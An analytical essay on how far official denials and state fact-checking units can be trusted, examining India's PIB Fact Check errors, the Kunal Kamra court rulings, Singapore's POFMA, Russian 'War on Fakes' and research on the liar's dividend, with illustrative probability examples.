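On 16 December 2020 the unit labelled a notice advertising 2,000 jobs at the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic security agency, "fake", reasoning that the Bureau recruits through national examinations. The notice was genuine and was about to appear in Employment News, a weekly that belongs to the same ministry as the unit. The next day Employment News announced that the Bureau had confirmed the advertisement in writing, and the unit deleted its tweet, according to The Week's *Govt handle 'fact-checks' PIB Fact Check on Intelligence Bureau recruitment*. Government sources quoted in ThePrint's *PIB Fact Check Unit calls IB job notice 'fake', then deletes tweet* thought the notice might have skipped some levels of checking, and said the Bureau itself had alerted the ministry.

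Nobody in government stood to gain from this mistake, so it is better evidence of haste than of bias. The correction was quick because a powerful agency wanted its advertisement to run. A newspaper whose story the unit has wrongly called fake lacks that leverage, and the unit's FAQ doesn't describe a way to appeal.

The second error came six months earlier. News outlets had reported that the Special Task Force of the Uttar Pradesh police had told its staff and their families to delete 52 Chinese apps from their phones. On 19 June 2020 PIB Fact Check called the news false and said that the force had issued no such advisory. The force's inspector general, Amitabh Yash, confirmed to Alt News, an independent fact-checker, that the order was real. A local channel also showed it pinned to the noticeboard at the force's office. Uttar Pradesh runs its own police, so by the unit's own test it should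 not have checked this claim. India TV, a news channel, also published a fact-check that called the order fake.

The third case is less clear-cut. On 20 April 2023 The Wire published an article based on figures PIB had supplied under the Right to Information Act, which showed 118,948 queries and 1,223 fact-checks. PIB Fact Check called the article "misleading" and made five points. Two only updated the totals, to 119,572 queries and 1,225 fact-checks. Two more were that only 39,336 of the queries had been actionable and that the unit had answered each of those individually. The last was that The Wire had mistaken the number of posts for the number of queries the unit had acted on.

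Two lawyers from the Internet Freedom Foundation, the digital-rights group that had requested the figures, replied that PIB had not mentioned the private answers in its letter or explained what it meant by a fact-check. They added that the article had discussed actionable queries, using figures that ministers had given to parliament. They are plainly right about the numbers. PIB's last point is partly fair, because a headline saying that the unit "acted on" 1,223 queries would give readers too low a figure if staff had really answered 39,336. A clarification would have fixed that. The unit also defines "misleading" as implying an intention to deceive, and none of its five points supports that charge against journalists who had quoted its letter.

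### Verdicts that remain in dispute

Critics often list these three cases alongside others in which the unit has not proved its verdict but nobody has disproved it either.

In April 2020 the magazine The Caravan reported that a national task force of 21 scientists, appointed by the Indian Council of Medical Research, had not met in the week before Modi extended the country's lockdown. The council rejected the report in a short tweet, and PIB Fact Check called it "false" and "baseless". The reporter, Vidya Krishnan, asked both bodies for the minutes of the meetings. She told Newslaundry, which published Tiwari's article, that neither replied. Tiwari uses the case to distinguish repudiating a claim (rejecting it) from refuting it (showing that it is false). The council may have been right, but minutes would have been an easy way to prove it, so its failure to produce them counts somewhat against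 the denial.

The deaths on the migrant trains are harder to judge. During the 2020 lockdown, some passengers died on special trains that the railways ran to take workers home. LatestLY's *'10 Lives Lost on Shramik Trains'* reports that when posts blamed hunger for ten deaths, PIB Fact Check answered that nobody could determine the cause without a proper autopsy. That is a sound reason to call the hunger claim unproven, but it applies equally to the unit's own posts, which attributed deaths to earlier illness or recent medical treatment without publishing medical records. Alt News investigated four of the deaths in a report that The Wire republished. The families' accounts differed from the unit's, and Alt News judged three of the four fact-checks unsubstantiated.

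One of these cases has evidence on both sides. A woman died on 25 May, about two hours before her train reached Muzaffarpur in Bihar. Her brother-in-law, who was travelling with her, had filed a police complaint saying she was physically and mentally ill. He later told reporters that she had no illness, though he confirmed that the passengers had received some food (The Wire). The complaint supports the unit's version but falls well short of establishing the cause of death.

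In other disputes the unit answered a slightly different claim from the one in the report. In March 2024 The Wire listed five alleged errors by the unit, and two of them follow this pattern. One concerns a border guard who died in the violence in the north-eastern state of Manipur. The Wire had reported that his family had not received the compensation the home minister had promised from the state and central governments. The unit called this fake because the family had received 1.6 million rupees, but that money came from the force's own group insurance scheme, so The Wire's report could still be true.

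The other concerns Chinese troops on the disputed border. On 2 June 2020 the unit objected to reports that the defence minister had admitted that Chinese soldiers had crossed to the Indian side. It said he had been referring to the two countries' differing perceptions of where the line runs. The Wire notes that two months later the defence ministry conceded in a document that a transgression had happened, then took the document down. The document discredits the impression the unit's post left with readers, but it does not show what the minister had meant in his interview, which was the post's subject.

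### What the unit left unchecked in May 2025

A fact-checker can also mislead by its choice of which claims to check, even if all its verdicts are correct. Alt News examined PIB Fact Check's choices during the conflict that began on 7 May 2025, when India struck targets in Pakistan in what it called Operation Sindoor. PIB Fact Check posted 68 fact-checks about the operation on X between 7 and 16 May, and Alt News counted two that concerned media outlets. One corrected an NDTV item about closed air routes, and the other passed on a local official's denial of a Times Now report of explosions at Jaipur airport.

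The count seems to cover only Indian outlets that the unit identified. The same article mentions two fact-checks that named Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, and one that used an India Today screenshot with the channel's name and logo blurred. Including these would raise the number to five, which is still small given what Indian television was broadcasting. The unit did not correct the several channels that announced on 9 May that the Indian navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, though the port's operator said the next morning that it was working normally. It also did not correct the other channels that reported an Indian attack on Islamabad, or the several that described a schoolteacher killed by Pakistani shelling in Kashmir as a terrorist.

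If the unit checks only claims about the Indian government, that would excuse its silence on a false story that Pakistan's army chief had resigned. It would not excuse its silence on the story that the Indian navy had destroyed Karachi's port, which was a claim about the Indian government. The unit warned the public about video-game footage that people were passing off as scenes from the war, but did not correct the channel Aaj Tak for airing such footage. In an earlier review, Alt News found that the unit had published several fact-checks of opposition politicians and none of anyone from the governing party.

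None of this shows that any of the 68 verdicts was wrong, and some were easy to verify. The unit traced a picture said to show a downed Rafale, a French-built fighter jet, to the crash of an older MiG-21 in Punjab in 2021 (Onmanorama (2025)). BOOM, an independent fact-checker, also identified an image in circulation as that crash. Proof that the picture is old doesn't establish that no Rafale was lost. A video of an "attack" on Hazira port in Gujarat showed an oil tanker explosion from July 2021, according to another Onmanorama (2025) round-up. But the list with the Rafale picture also included a claim that Pakistan had destroyed an Indian brigade headquarters, which the unit called fake without offering anything a reader could check.

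The junior information minister, L. Murugan, told parliament that the unit had helped to stop "misleading and anti-India narratives", according to *PIB Fact Check Unit Debunks 2,913 Fake Claims, Blocks 1,400 URLs*. His description fits the pattern that Alt News found. An office that aims to counter anti-India stories has little reason to correct false ones that flatter India, so its silence about a report of an Indian victory is no sign that the report is true.

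### The argument that the government knows its own business

PIB justifies the unit by citing the information ministry's legal duty to tell the public about government policy. It argues that this duty includes countering false information, and that fabricated claims about an elected government can inflame conflicts and even endanger lives. On this view, the rule about official sources is a strength, at least for checking whether a ministry has issued a circular.

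The argument is a good one for questions of that kind, which are probably most of those the unit receives. The unit's two clearest errors, in June and December 2020, don't count against the argument. In both cases, the question was whether an office had issued a document, and the office that knew the answer contradicted PIB Fact Check, which apparently hadn't asked it.

The argument is weaker when a ministry has a reason to conceal what it knows, unless the unit publishes the records behind its verdict. In the source-code dispute, PIB's post did not mention the June 2025 memorandum that the hardware manufacturers later cited. According to a press report on LexisNexis, that memorandum replaced the disclosure rule with a requirement for an internal test report that leaves out intellectual property.

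### Why nobody knows the unit's error rate

Critics' lists of errors can't show how often the unit is wrong, because critics look for mistakes and look hardest at verdicts on their own work. The Wire was itself the target in three of the five cases on its list. Dividing the three errors described above by 3,220 posts gives about 0.1%, but that figure is just as uninformative, because it assumes that all the other verdicts were correct and nobody has checked them.

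The errors that come to light are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders learned of the two from 2020 because a security agency complained and a police chief confirmed his own order. If a ministry falsely denies something only its own staff know about, there may never be an outside document to expose it. The unit also directs people to its social media accounts for a complete set of its fact-checks, but those accounts no longer include the Intelligence Bureau tweet, which it deleted.

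To measure how often the unit wrongly rejects critical news reports, a researcher could save its posts as they appear, draw a random sample of those rejections, and judge each one on evidence from outside the ministry concerned. Many cases would stay unresolved, as The Caravan's story has. Until someone does this, the unit's procedure offers a rough guide. Because staff take the ministry's word and exclude the reporter's evidence, whether the unit calls a true and damaging report "fake" depends mainly on whether the ministry denies it.

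## What court challenges to state fact-checking do and do not show

PIB Fact Check's labels have no legal force of their own. In 2023 the Indian government made a rule that would have given them some, and the comedian Kunal Kamra challenged it in court and won in 2024. The judges were deciding what platforms must do when the government labels a post. They did not examine whether any label was correct, so the ruling is not a finding that the unit's labels are unreliable.

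### The rule and the challenge

Indian law shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts if the platforms take certain precautions. This protection is called safe harbour. On 6 April 2023 the government added a precaution. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), platforms had to make "reasonable efforts" to keep information about the central government's business off their sites if an official fact-check unit had identified it as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that failed to do so would lose safe harbour and could face prosecution over its users' posts.

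Kamra said the rule would severely restrict his political satire. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines brought their own petitions because their members also publish on social media.

The rule could not operate until the government named a fact-checking unit. In April 2023 the government promised the Bombay High Court that it would hold off on naming one, and it extended that promise eleven times. The judges therefore had no takedown under the rule to examine when they decided the case.

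### Why the first two judges disagreed

On 31 January 2024 the two judges who had heard *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected Matters* disagreed on every point. One of them, Patel (2024), would have struck the rule down. He objected that a government unit would rule on claims about the government, which made the government a judge in its own cause. The person who wrote a post would get no hearing, and the unit would not have to disclose its material or give reasons. PIB Fact Check already worked in much this way, as its reply about the Aadhaar verdict shows, but its verdicts did not oblige anyone to act.

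Patel also objected to the rule's undefined term "misleading", which he called "entirely subjective". PIB's own definition, which requires an intention to deceive, was not in the rule. The challengers gave the example of someone who criticises economic policy using figures that the unit then flags as fake.

He expected the rule to have a chilling effect, with platforms removing lawful posts to stay out of trouble. A platform gains little by defending one user's post and risks a lot if it loses safe harbour, and the government regulates its business in many other ways. The challengers' lawyer later told the Supreme Court that commercial caution also explained why no platform had gone to court.

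The government argued that it was "best placed" to know the truth about its own affairs. Patel answered that the same is true of every citizen and organisation. The State Bank of India, for example, presumably knows its own business, but it has no special legal power over posts about itself. Patel's answer is a good reply to the claim that the government deserves such a power, but it does not show that readers should ignore what the government or the bank knows about itself.

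The other judge, Gokhale (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters*, upheld the rule. She read it as covering only information that a user knew to be false and shared on purpose, so satire, criticism and honest mistakes were safe. A platform would not have to remove a labelled post, because adding a disclaimer would count as a reasonable effort. If the dispute reached court, the platform could defend the post there. The government's lawyer told her that platforms had asked for an official body to check claims about the government.

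Gokhale held that courts cannot presume officials to be biased merely because the government appointed them. People who check claims about government policy need access to government records, and officials have it. She considered the challenge premature because nobody yet knew how the new unit would work, and anyone it wronged could sue later.

Her reading would have made the rule much milder, but the limits she relied on are hard to find in its text. She also accepted that a platform cannot determine what a user knew or intended. The safest course for a platform is therefore to treat every labelled post alike, whether it is an honest mistake or a lie.

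### One day in force, then defeat

The case went to a third judge, who declined on 11 March 2024 to stop the government from naming a unit while he considered the main question (Chandurkar, 2024, *Kunal Kamra And Others Vs Union Of India And Others*). Nine days later the government named PIB Fact Check, which held the new power for about a day before the Supreme Court suspended the government's decision. The three Supreme Court judges said that the challenge raised serious constitutional questions but expressed no opinion on the answers.

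On 20 September 2024 Chandurkar sided with Patel. In passages quoted by Verdictum, he held that freedom of speech does not include a "right to the truth", and that the state has no responsibility to ensure that citizens receive only information its fact-checking unit has not called fake, false or misleading. He noted that the rule listed those three words as alternatives, so a post could break it just by being "misleading". He refused to save the rule by deleting that word or by accepting the government's assurance that a disclaimer would be enough. He also concluded that the words "knowingly and intentionally" did not apply to posts about the government's business, which removed the safeguard Gokhale had relied on most.

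Accounts differ on whether he endorsed the objection that the government would be a judge in its own cause. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* lists it as a reason for the decision. Chambers and Partners reports that he left the related question of natural justice (fair procedure) undecided because Gokhale had not ruled on it. The Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024) reproduces his seven conclusions, which include a breach of the constitutional right to equality but do not mention natural justice. On either account, an assistant would be wrong to tell users that "the court found PIB Fact Check biased".

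On 26 September a two-judge bench that included Gokhale gave effect to the majority view and struck down the amendment.

The government appealed 400 days late. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court excused the delay and agreed to hear the appeal, but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling, according to The Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal After Bombay HC Strikes Down*. Chief Justice Surya Kant expressed concern about fake messages on the army and national policy. One respondent's lawyer replied that existing rules allowed removal within 24 hours, and that platforms had taken down the content the government was citing. According to The Wire, when the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake".

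### What the ruling left in place

The High Court struck down a takedown power, under which platforms had to remove content or lose legal protection. The court did not stop PIB Fact Check from publishing. The challengers had not asked it to, and had argued that PIB's existing work made the new power unnecessary.

PIB Fact Check dates from 2019, and the High Court struck down an amendment to the IT rules, not the unit itself. News reports can obscure this. The Wire wrote that the court had struck down the notification "responsible for the setting up" of the unit. A model that relied on that report could generate the claim that PIB Fact Check no longer legally exists.

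A model that retrieves a court order could also make the opposite mistake and treat a government clarification recited in it as confirmed by the court. The court may not have checked the clarification. In June 2026, for example, the Delhi High Court (2026) recited a PIB Fact Check clarification from 10 June in its order on a case about online posts attacking the judiciary.

The ruling did not end government takedowns either. *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) warned that the government could rebuild the power through another rule, which bars platforms from hosting information prohibited by any law but lacks the safeguards attached to formal blocking orders. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reported that by August 2026 officials were using section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act to make platforms remove posts with little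 transparency. Kamra has also challenged Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reported that the court adjourned that case on 11 September 2026 without setting a new date.

### What a lawsuit should do to the likelihood ratio

A pending lawsuit about an office's powers should not change the ratio, because it provides no new information about how often the office denies true or false claims.

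Kamra's victory does not show whether the labels are accurate, and a government victory in the Supreme Court would not either. Patel wrote that the case was "not a question of trust", and most of his objections would apply to a unit that had never made a mistake. Gokhale upheld the rule partly because the law presumes officials to be fair until someone proves otherwise. Courts need presumptions like this to decide cases, but the presumptions do not measure how accurate officials have been.

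A ruling can still matter indirectly by changing an office's incentive to issue false labels. A takedown power makes false denials more tempting, because the office can remove a true report as well as contradict it. But a label with legal consequences also gives its target a stronger reason to sue, which might make officials more careful. In the earlier custody example, the ministry denied 80% of true reports, and a denied report was 77% likely to be true. If a takedown power raised the share of true reports denied to 90%, that probability would rise only to 79%. If fear of litigation lowered the share to 70%, the probability would fall only to 75%.

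Takedowns can do more damage to the rest of the evidence. Suppose that, before any denial, an assistant searches for posts by witnesses who support the custody report. It has a 60% chance of finding one if the report is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding none would lower the report's probability from 80% to 64%. If takedowns halve both chances, finding none should lower it only to 75%. An assistant that ignored the takedowns would be too sceptical of the report, even if it gave the government's label no weight.

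A ruling on whether a particular denial was true would be much better evidence about the office. The Kamra case could not have led to such a ruling, but courts elsewhere have come closer to issuing one.

### Singapore, France and the United States

Singapore's courts do rule on particular statements. Under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), a 2019 law, a minister can order someone to publish a correction notice alongside a statement the minister considers false. The recipient can ask the High Court to set the order aside, for instance because the statement is true. In early 2020 one High Court judge held that the minister had to prove the statement false, and another held that the burden lay on the person who made it. The Court of Appeal settled the question in October 2021, placing the burden on the person challenging the order.

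One of the appeals came from The Online Citizen, a news website that had reported a Malaysian rights group's allegations about how prison officers carried out hangings. The website had to make the case against the order, even though outsiders could hardly inspect the evidence for such a claim, and it lost. The court partly allowed a second appeal, by the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, so these challenges can partly succeed.

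The burden of proof affects how much readers can learn when an order survives a challenge. Suppose challengers must prove their statements true, and can do so for 30% of true statements and no false ones. All orders against false statements then survive, as do 70% of orders against true ones, so an order is only about 1.4 times as likely to survive if the statement is false. If ministers must instead prove falsity, and succeed for 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones, an order is 8 times as likely to survive if the statement is false. These figures are invented, but a challenger's failure is generally the weakest evidence where the government holds the records that could prove the challenger right.

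In spring 2020 the French government opened a web page that collected articles about COVID-19 from fact-checkers at news outlets, including Le Monde and Libération. Journalists objected that the state was making itself the judge of which reporting to trust. Their national union, the SNJ, challenged the page before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the government withdrew it in early May, before the court ruled. The dispute gave readers no reason to doubt the articles, which independent newsrooms had written. But the government could have left out any that embarrassed it, so a fact-check's absence from the page was not evidence that the fact-check was wrong.

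American courts apply a presumption of regularity, which means judges assume that officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The presumption covers official conduct, not the truth of press statements, but in practice it often leads judges to accept a department's account of what it did and why.

Some judges have questioned or withheld the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials act properly, in cases involving the Trump administration. In August 2025 Judge Paul Friedman, in a case about federal employees' union rights, wrote that the president might have forfeited it. In early 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai rejected the Justice Department's demand for Oregon's unredacted voter rolls. He wrote that the presumption no longer held, and that he had to compare the department's assurances about the data with its public statements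 to the contrary.

Such rulings can provide more direct evidence about truthfulness than the Kamra judgments do, because judges sometimes check a specific official account against the record. In September 2025, for example, Judge Timothy Kelly blocked the removal of Guatemalan children after finding no evidence for the government's claim that their parents had asked for their return. That is a reason to give less weight to the administration's later statements about deportations. It is much weaker evidence about a federal agency's denial on an unrelated subject. Because judges see only the disputes that people bring to court, we could not use even a long list of such rulings to work out how often officials' statements are false.

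## How official denials differ between democracies and autocracies

Several things can expose or punish a false denial: judges who check official accounts against the record, a press free to contradict the government, public access to records, elections, and penalties for officials who lie. Democracies tend to have more of these than autocracies do, so believing denials from democracies and doubting the rest is a fair first guess, but it is wrong often enough that an assistant should not rely on it.

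### What makes a false denial costly

An official who is thinking of denying a true story gains something if the lie holds and loses something if it comes out. Lying pays when

chance of exposure < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If an official would lose four times as much from being exposed as they would gain from a successful lie, they can expect to gain from lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Reporters, open records and courts mainly raise the chance of exposure, while elections and penalties mainly increase what the official loses if exposed.

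Suppose that in a country with a lively press, the chance of exposure is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across true and damaging stories. An official who follows the rule above will deny 20% of them. In a country where the chance is spread evenly from 0 to 25%, the same official will deny 80%. If officials in both countries deny 95% of false stories, a false story is 4.75 times as likely to be denied as a true one in the first country, but only 1.19 times as likely in the second. After a denial, the probability that a report is true would fall from 80% to 46% in the first country and to 77% in the second. These figures are invented, but they show how denials can be stronger evidence in a democracy even if its officials are no more honest by nature.

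When the press is free, a denial's going unchallenged is also evidence that it is true. Suppose reporters would disprove 60% of false denials within a month and wrongly appear to disprove 5% of honest ones. An honest denial is then about 2.4 times as likely as a false one to survive the month, and its survival further lowers the probability of the custody report from 77% to 59%. If reporters would expose only 5% of false denials and wrongly discredit 1% of honest ones, a month without a challenge lowers that probability by less than one percentage point. Laws can suppress such challenges. The Conversation's *Three fact-checking challenges in Southeast Asia* lists defamation, official-secrets and lèse-majesté laws (which punish insults to a monarch) among the obstacles to checking officials' claims in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

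People without a leaked document can still check a denial by requesting government records. A request can reveal what the denial was based on, as one did with PIB Fact Check's Aadhaar verdict, but the answer may take months, which worries an official less if he expects to have left by then. Information laws also commonly exempt defence and intelligence, where governments have the most to hide. Courts can go further by ordering an official to produce documents or testify under oath. Independent judges also protect reporters who contradict the government.

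Elections give opposition parties a reason to look for government lies and give voters a chance to punish the government for them. This deterrent is weakest just before polling day, when a lie only has to go undetected for a week. Officials who lie to a court or a parliament may face prosecution or have to resign, but a false statement to reporters usually breaks no law. A denial that a minister repeats under oath therefore deserves more weight than the same words in a press release.

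Some autocracies punish people who tell the truth. The Soviet government executed the civil servants who ran the 1937 census because it disliked their findings, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* In March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A press officer under such rules would deny almost any true story that hurt the government, and few people inside the country could safely object.

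None of these features does much to deter lying on its own. A severe penalty won't deter a lie that nobody can expose, and exposure won't deter an official who loses little by it. If the loss from exposure is only a quarter of the gain from a successful lie, lying benefits the official on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 80%. The official in the country with the lively press would then deny 80% of true stories, the same share as the official in the closed country.

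### What night-time lights show about official figures

Nobody has counted false denials across the world's governments. The closest substitute is a measure of how much governments exaggerate economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported national output (GDP) with satellite measurements of light at night. This light increases as economies grow, and governments can't easily fake it.

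Martinez compared growth in night-time light with reported GDP growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. The same growth in light went with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, reporting 2.7% when true growth is 2%. If a government did this for 20 years, its economy would look about 15% larger than it was.

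The gap persisted when Martinez allowed for economic structure and level of development. These differences could have explained it without any misreporting, since an economy built on mining may give off less light for each dollar it produces than one built on shops and offices. The gap was also wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, as one would expect from misreporting. However, the method treats democracies as the baseline, so it measures how much more autocracies exaggerate and can't show that democracies report honestly.

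Martinez, quoted in VOA (2022), lists checks on official statistics in democracies: reporters who scrutinise the numbers, opposition legislators who ask questions, and freedom of information requests. A false denial in a democracy faces much the same checks.

His breakdown of the figures is more useful for judging a particular statement. In an interview for the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), he explains that autocracies avoid inflating the parts of GDP that outsiders can validate, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no third party checks. Discounting all of a government's figures by 35% would therefore correct the trade data too much and the rest too little. Similarly, it is probably harder for a government to deny a shipment that a foreign port has logged than an order that only its own ministry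 holds.

### State fact-checkers under limited press freedom

By late 2019, governments in Southeast Asia were issuing correction orders and running "fake news centers" to monitor and "rectify" online claims, according to Verfassungsblog's *Truth vs. Free Speech* (2019). Schuldt's *Official Truths in a War on Fake News* (2021) examined more than 2,700 posts by Malaysia's Sebenarnya.my, Singapore's Factually and Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center, and found no propagandistic abuse. The sites did not excessively defend their governments or accuse political opponents, although Schuldt notes that Factually had recently begun to target government critics personally.

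Schuldt concludes that the corrections still mainly kept up the impression of a constant fake news threat, which helped prepare the public for restrictive laws. *A Review of Anti-Misinformation/Disinformation Measures and Actions Taken by Governments* (2025) recounts that Malaysia passed the region's first fake news law in 2018 and later repealed it. Corrections could serve this political purpose even if they were all accurate. Schuldt's findings concern how the sites used their corrections and don't measure how often the sites were wrong. But they count against treating every post from a state body in a country with limited press freedom as propaganda.

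*Arbiters of Truth* (Alam, Bilal and Hossain, 2025) cites Schuldt for the view that these sites shielded their governments from criticism, but Schuldt's abstract reports nearly the opposite. An assistant that retrieved only the later paper would probably repeat the mistake.

Between September 2022 and February 2023, the fact-check account of Pakistan's information ministry posted 17 items, all political and all defending the government or people connected with it. Each carried the same English text condemning fake news as unethical and illegal. The account offered a rebuttal only once, to a claim that a parliamentary trip to Canada had cost 1.6 million dollars, and the press release it published did not give the real cost. Soch Fact Check, an independent Pakistani organisation, published 87 items in two of those months, about a third of them political.

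India's unit covered a much wider range of subjects than its Pakistani counterpart, but Alam and colleagues found that neither gave reasons for its labels, even though the Economist Intelligence Unit classes India as a flawed democracy and Pakistan as a hybrid regime. The sample is small, and the researchers read only posts and headlines.

### What exposure costs an authoritarian government

Wang and Huang tested how people respond when they learn that a Chinese government body issued a false denial. According to Big Think, one group of participants read a rumour about car registration policy, a second also saw the government's denial, and a third learned that the rumour had proved true after the government denied it. The denial lowered belief in the rumour. Learning that the rumour was true raised belief again and left people slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

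Three weeks later, the researchers showed a rumour and a denial to the third group and to some new participants. Those who had seen the earlier denial proved false were much less likely to believe this one, and they were also less satisfied with the government. Exposure therefore damages an authoritarian government for weeks. But Wang and Huang point out that false denials come to light less often in authoritarian countries, which lack independent news media and fact-checkers, so the risk of exposure won't deter these governments much.

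One false denial that was exposed concerned Wang Lijun, a vice mayor and former police chief who fled to an American consulate in February 2012. His city's government said he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and the phrase became a joke on the Chinese internet. The city would have struggled to hide the truth because a foreign government knew where he had been.

Lies that flatter a government may damage it even less. Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, gave 2,236 people in China falsely positive news about the economy or air pollution, which raised support for the government. Even after a credible source corrected the news, trust and support were at least as high as in the control groups. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. But if the contrast holds up, a Chinese ministry risks less with a false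 boast than with a false denial, so a reader should trust "air quality has improved" less than "we have not changed the registration rules".

### "War on Fakes" and parallel fact-checking

War on Fakes, a Russian website and Telegram channel, appeared soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. PolitiFact reviewed more than 380 items the site published in English between March and July and found them full of falsehoods (reprinted in GIJN's *How a Purported Fact-Checking Site Spreads Russian Propaganda*). On 4 April, for example, War on Fakes claimed that somebody had laid out bodies in the town of Bucha after Russian troops left around 30 March. Satellite images that The New York Times examined show bodies lying in the streets from at least 11 March.

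Readers could have caught some of the falsehoods without satellite images. On 10 March the site claimed that there were no pregnant women in a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol, but on 2 April it mentioned the pregnant women in the maternity ward. It first explained the missile strike on Kramatorsk station as a Ukrainian aiming error, and a day later as a deliberate attempt to stop civilians from leaving. At least one of two incompatible accounts of an event must be false, so a model that has both texts can detect the problem without independent evidence.

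The Telegram channels of Russia's defence and foreign ministries shared 29 of the stories, and several embassies shared others. The site did not reveal its backers and credited the work to unnamed administrators of "non-political" channels. In 2023 the European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog, an organisation close to the Kremlin, for spreading disinformation and operating War on Fakes, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). Moscow's city government founded ANO Dialog in 2019, according to EDMO's *Putin’s new plan to undermine fact-checking*.

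ANO Dialog and the state news agency TASS then set up the Global Fact-checking Network (GFCN), whose code anyone can sign. DW checked one of its articles, which put Romanian support for aid to refugees at 22%, and found that the survey it cited gave a much higher figure. The network also checks easier subjects. Sloane's *The truth is coming out* describes its investigation of a rumour that zookeepers would take a toy orangutan away from a baby macaque. The network was right about the macaque, but that is not evidence that its articles on the war are accurate.

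In Iran, fact-checkers linked to the regime presented AI-altered protest images as proof that the protests were "Western propaganda" (Asmolov, 2026, *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*). The alteration may be real, but it discredits only the image and doesn't show that the protest never happened. Outsiders had few ways to check, because the government cut off the internet for nearly three weeks (WNYC Studios, *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*). An assistant should not treat a lack of footage from a blackout as support for the official account.

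Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, warned in 2021 that authoritarian regimes could use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine footage of state violence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Technical-looking evidence can serve the same purpose. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, March 2026) discusses an image presented as a heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran. A coloured map is only as reliable as the method used to make it, but it may look like a test result even when a state body leaves that method out.

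Asmolov argues more broadly that each side in a conflict such as the war in Ukraine now has its own fact-checking system, and that people use their side's verdicts to dismiss the other side's claims. He fears that national AI models will deepen the division, and proposes that assistants present several perspectives instead of acting as judges of truth. He suggests separating verified facts from contested interpretations, and doesn't treat all claims as equally valid. He calls the idea exploratory and largely untested.

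The proposal suits questions such as who bears responsibility for a war. An assistant would do harm by applying it to when bodies appeared in Bucha, because satellite images settle that. A government could also make a settled fact "contested" by denying it often enough. Whether something is a matter of interpretation has to depend on the evidence, and the existence of two fact-checking systems is not evidence about what happened in Bucha.

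### When false denials pay in a democracy

Voters in a democracy can punish a politician for lying, but they don't always do so. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched real scandals in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans who no longer held office, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation and either said that nobody can know what is true these days or blamed opponents.

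In the two experiments that used both formats, these false claims raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations when participants had read about the scandal, a small to medium effect by the usual standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the false claim. Support also rose among people from the other party. Calling the story fake worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a plain denial.

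Video mostly removed the benefit, although blaming opponents still raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in the November 2022 experiment. This work predates the spread of realistic AI video, so video may remove less of the benefit now.

Oddly, the false claims did not consistently lower belief in the scandal. Some participants seem to have become more supportive of the politician without accepting his denial. If so, a politician can benefit from a denial that hardly anyone believes, and issuing one is weak evidence that he expected it to withstand scrutiny.

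The experiments tested individual politicians, and a ministry answering a report about deaths in custody may face different incentives. The experiments also offer some support for the view that a free press helps. In *Brief 85*, Williamson summarises a further test in which the politician lost the benefit of a false claim among participants who read a statement debunking it. Exposure can make lying damaging again, provided that people who saw the denial also see the correction.

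Ministers in democracies also call evidence fake. Schiff and colleagues give the example of Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister in 2017, who responded to reports of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". Taken literally, this claim is only about some old photos, and it could be true even if the reports of violence were accurate.

### Disputed statements on American government websites

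For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies showed "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. In November 2025 it rewrote the page, and Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) describes the new version as suggesting that vaccines may cause autism. The change stunned the agency's own scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025).

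The agency had not discovered a link between vaccines and autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that nine months later, research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of one. President Trump nonetheless blamed vaccines for a rise in autism when he ordered changes to childhood vaccination in August 2026. In *Trump and RFK Jr. Repeat False and Misleading Vaccine Claims*, Yandell and Cuno-Booth (2026) found a "deluge" of false and misleading claims in what he and Kennedy said at the signing.

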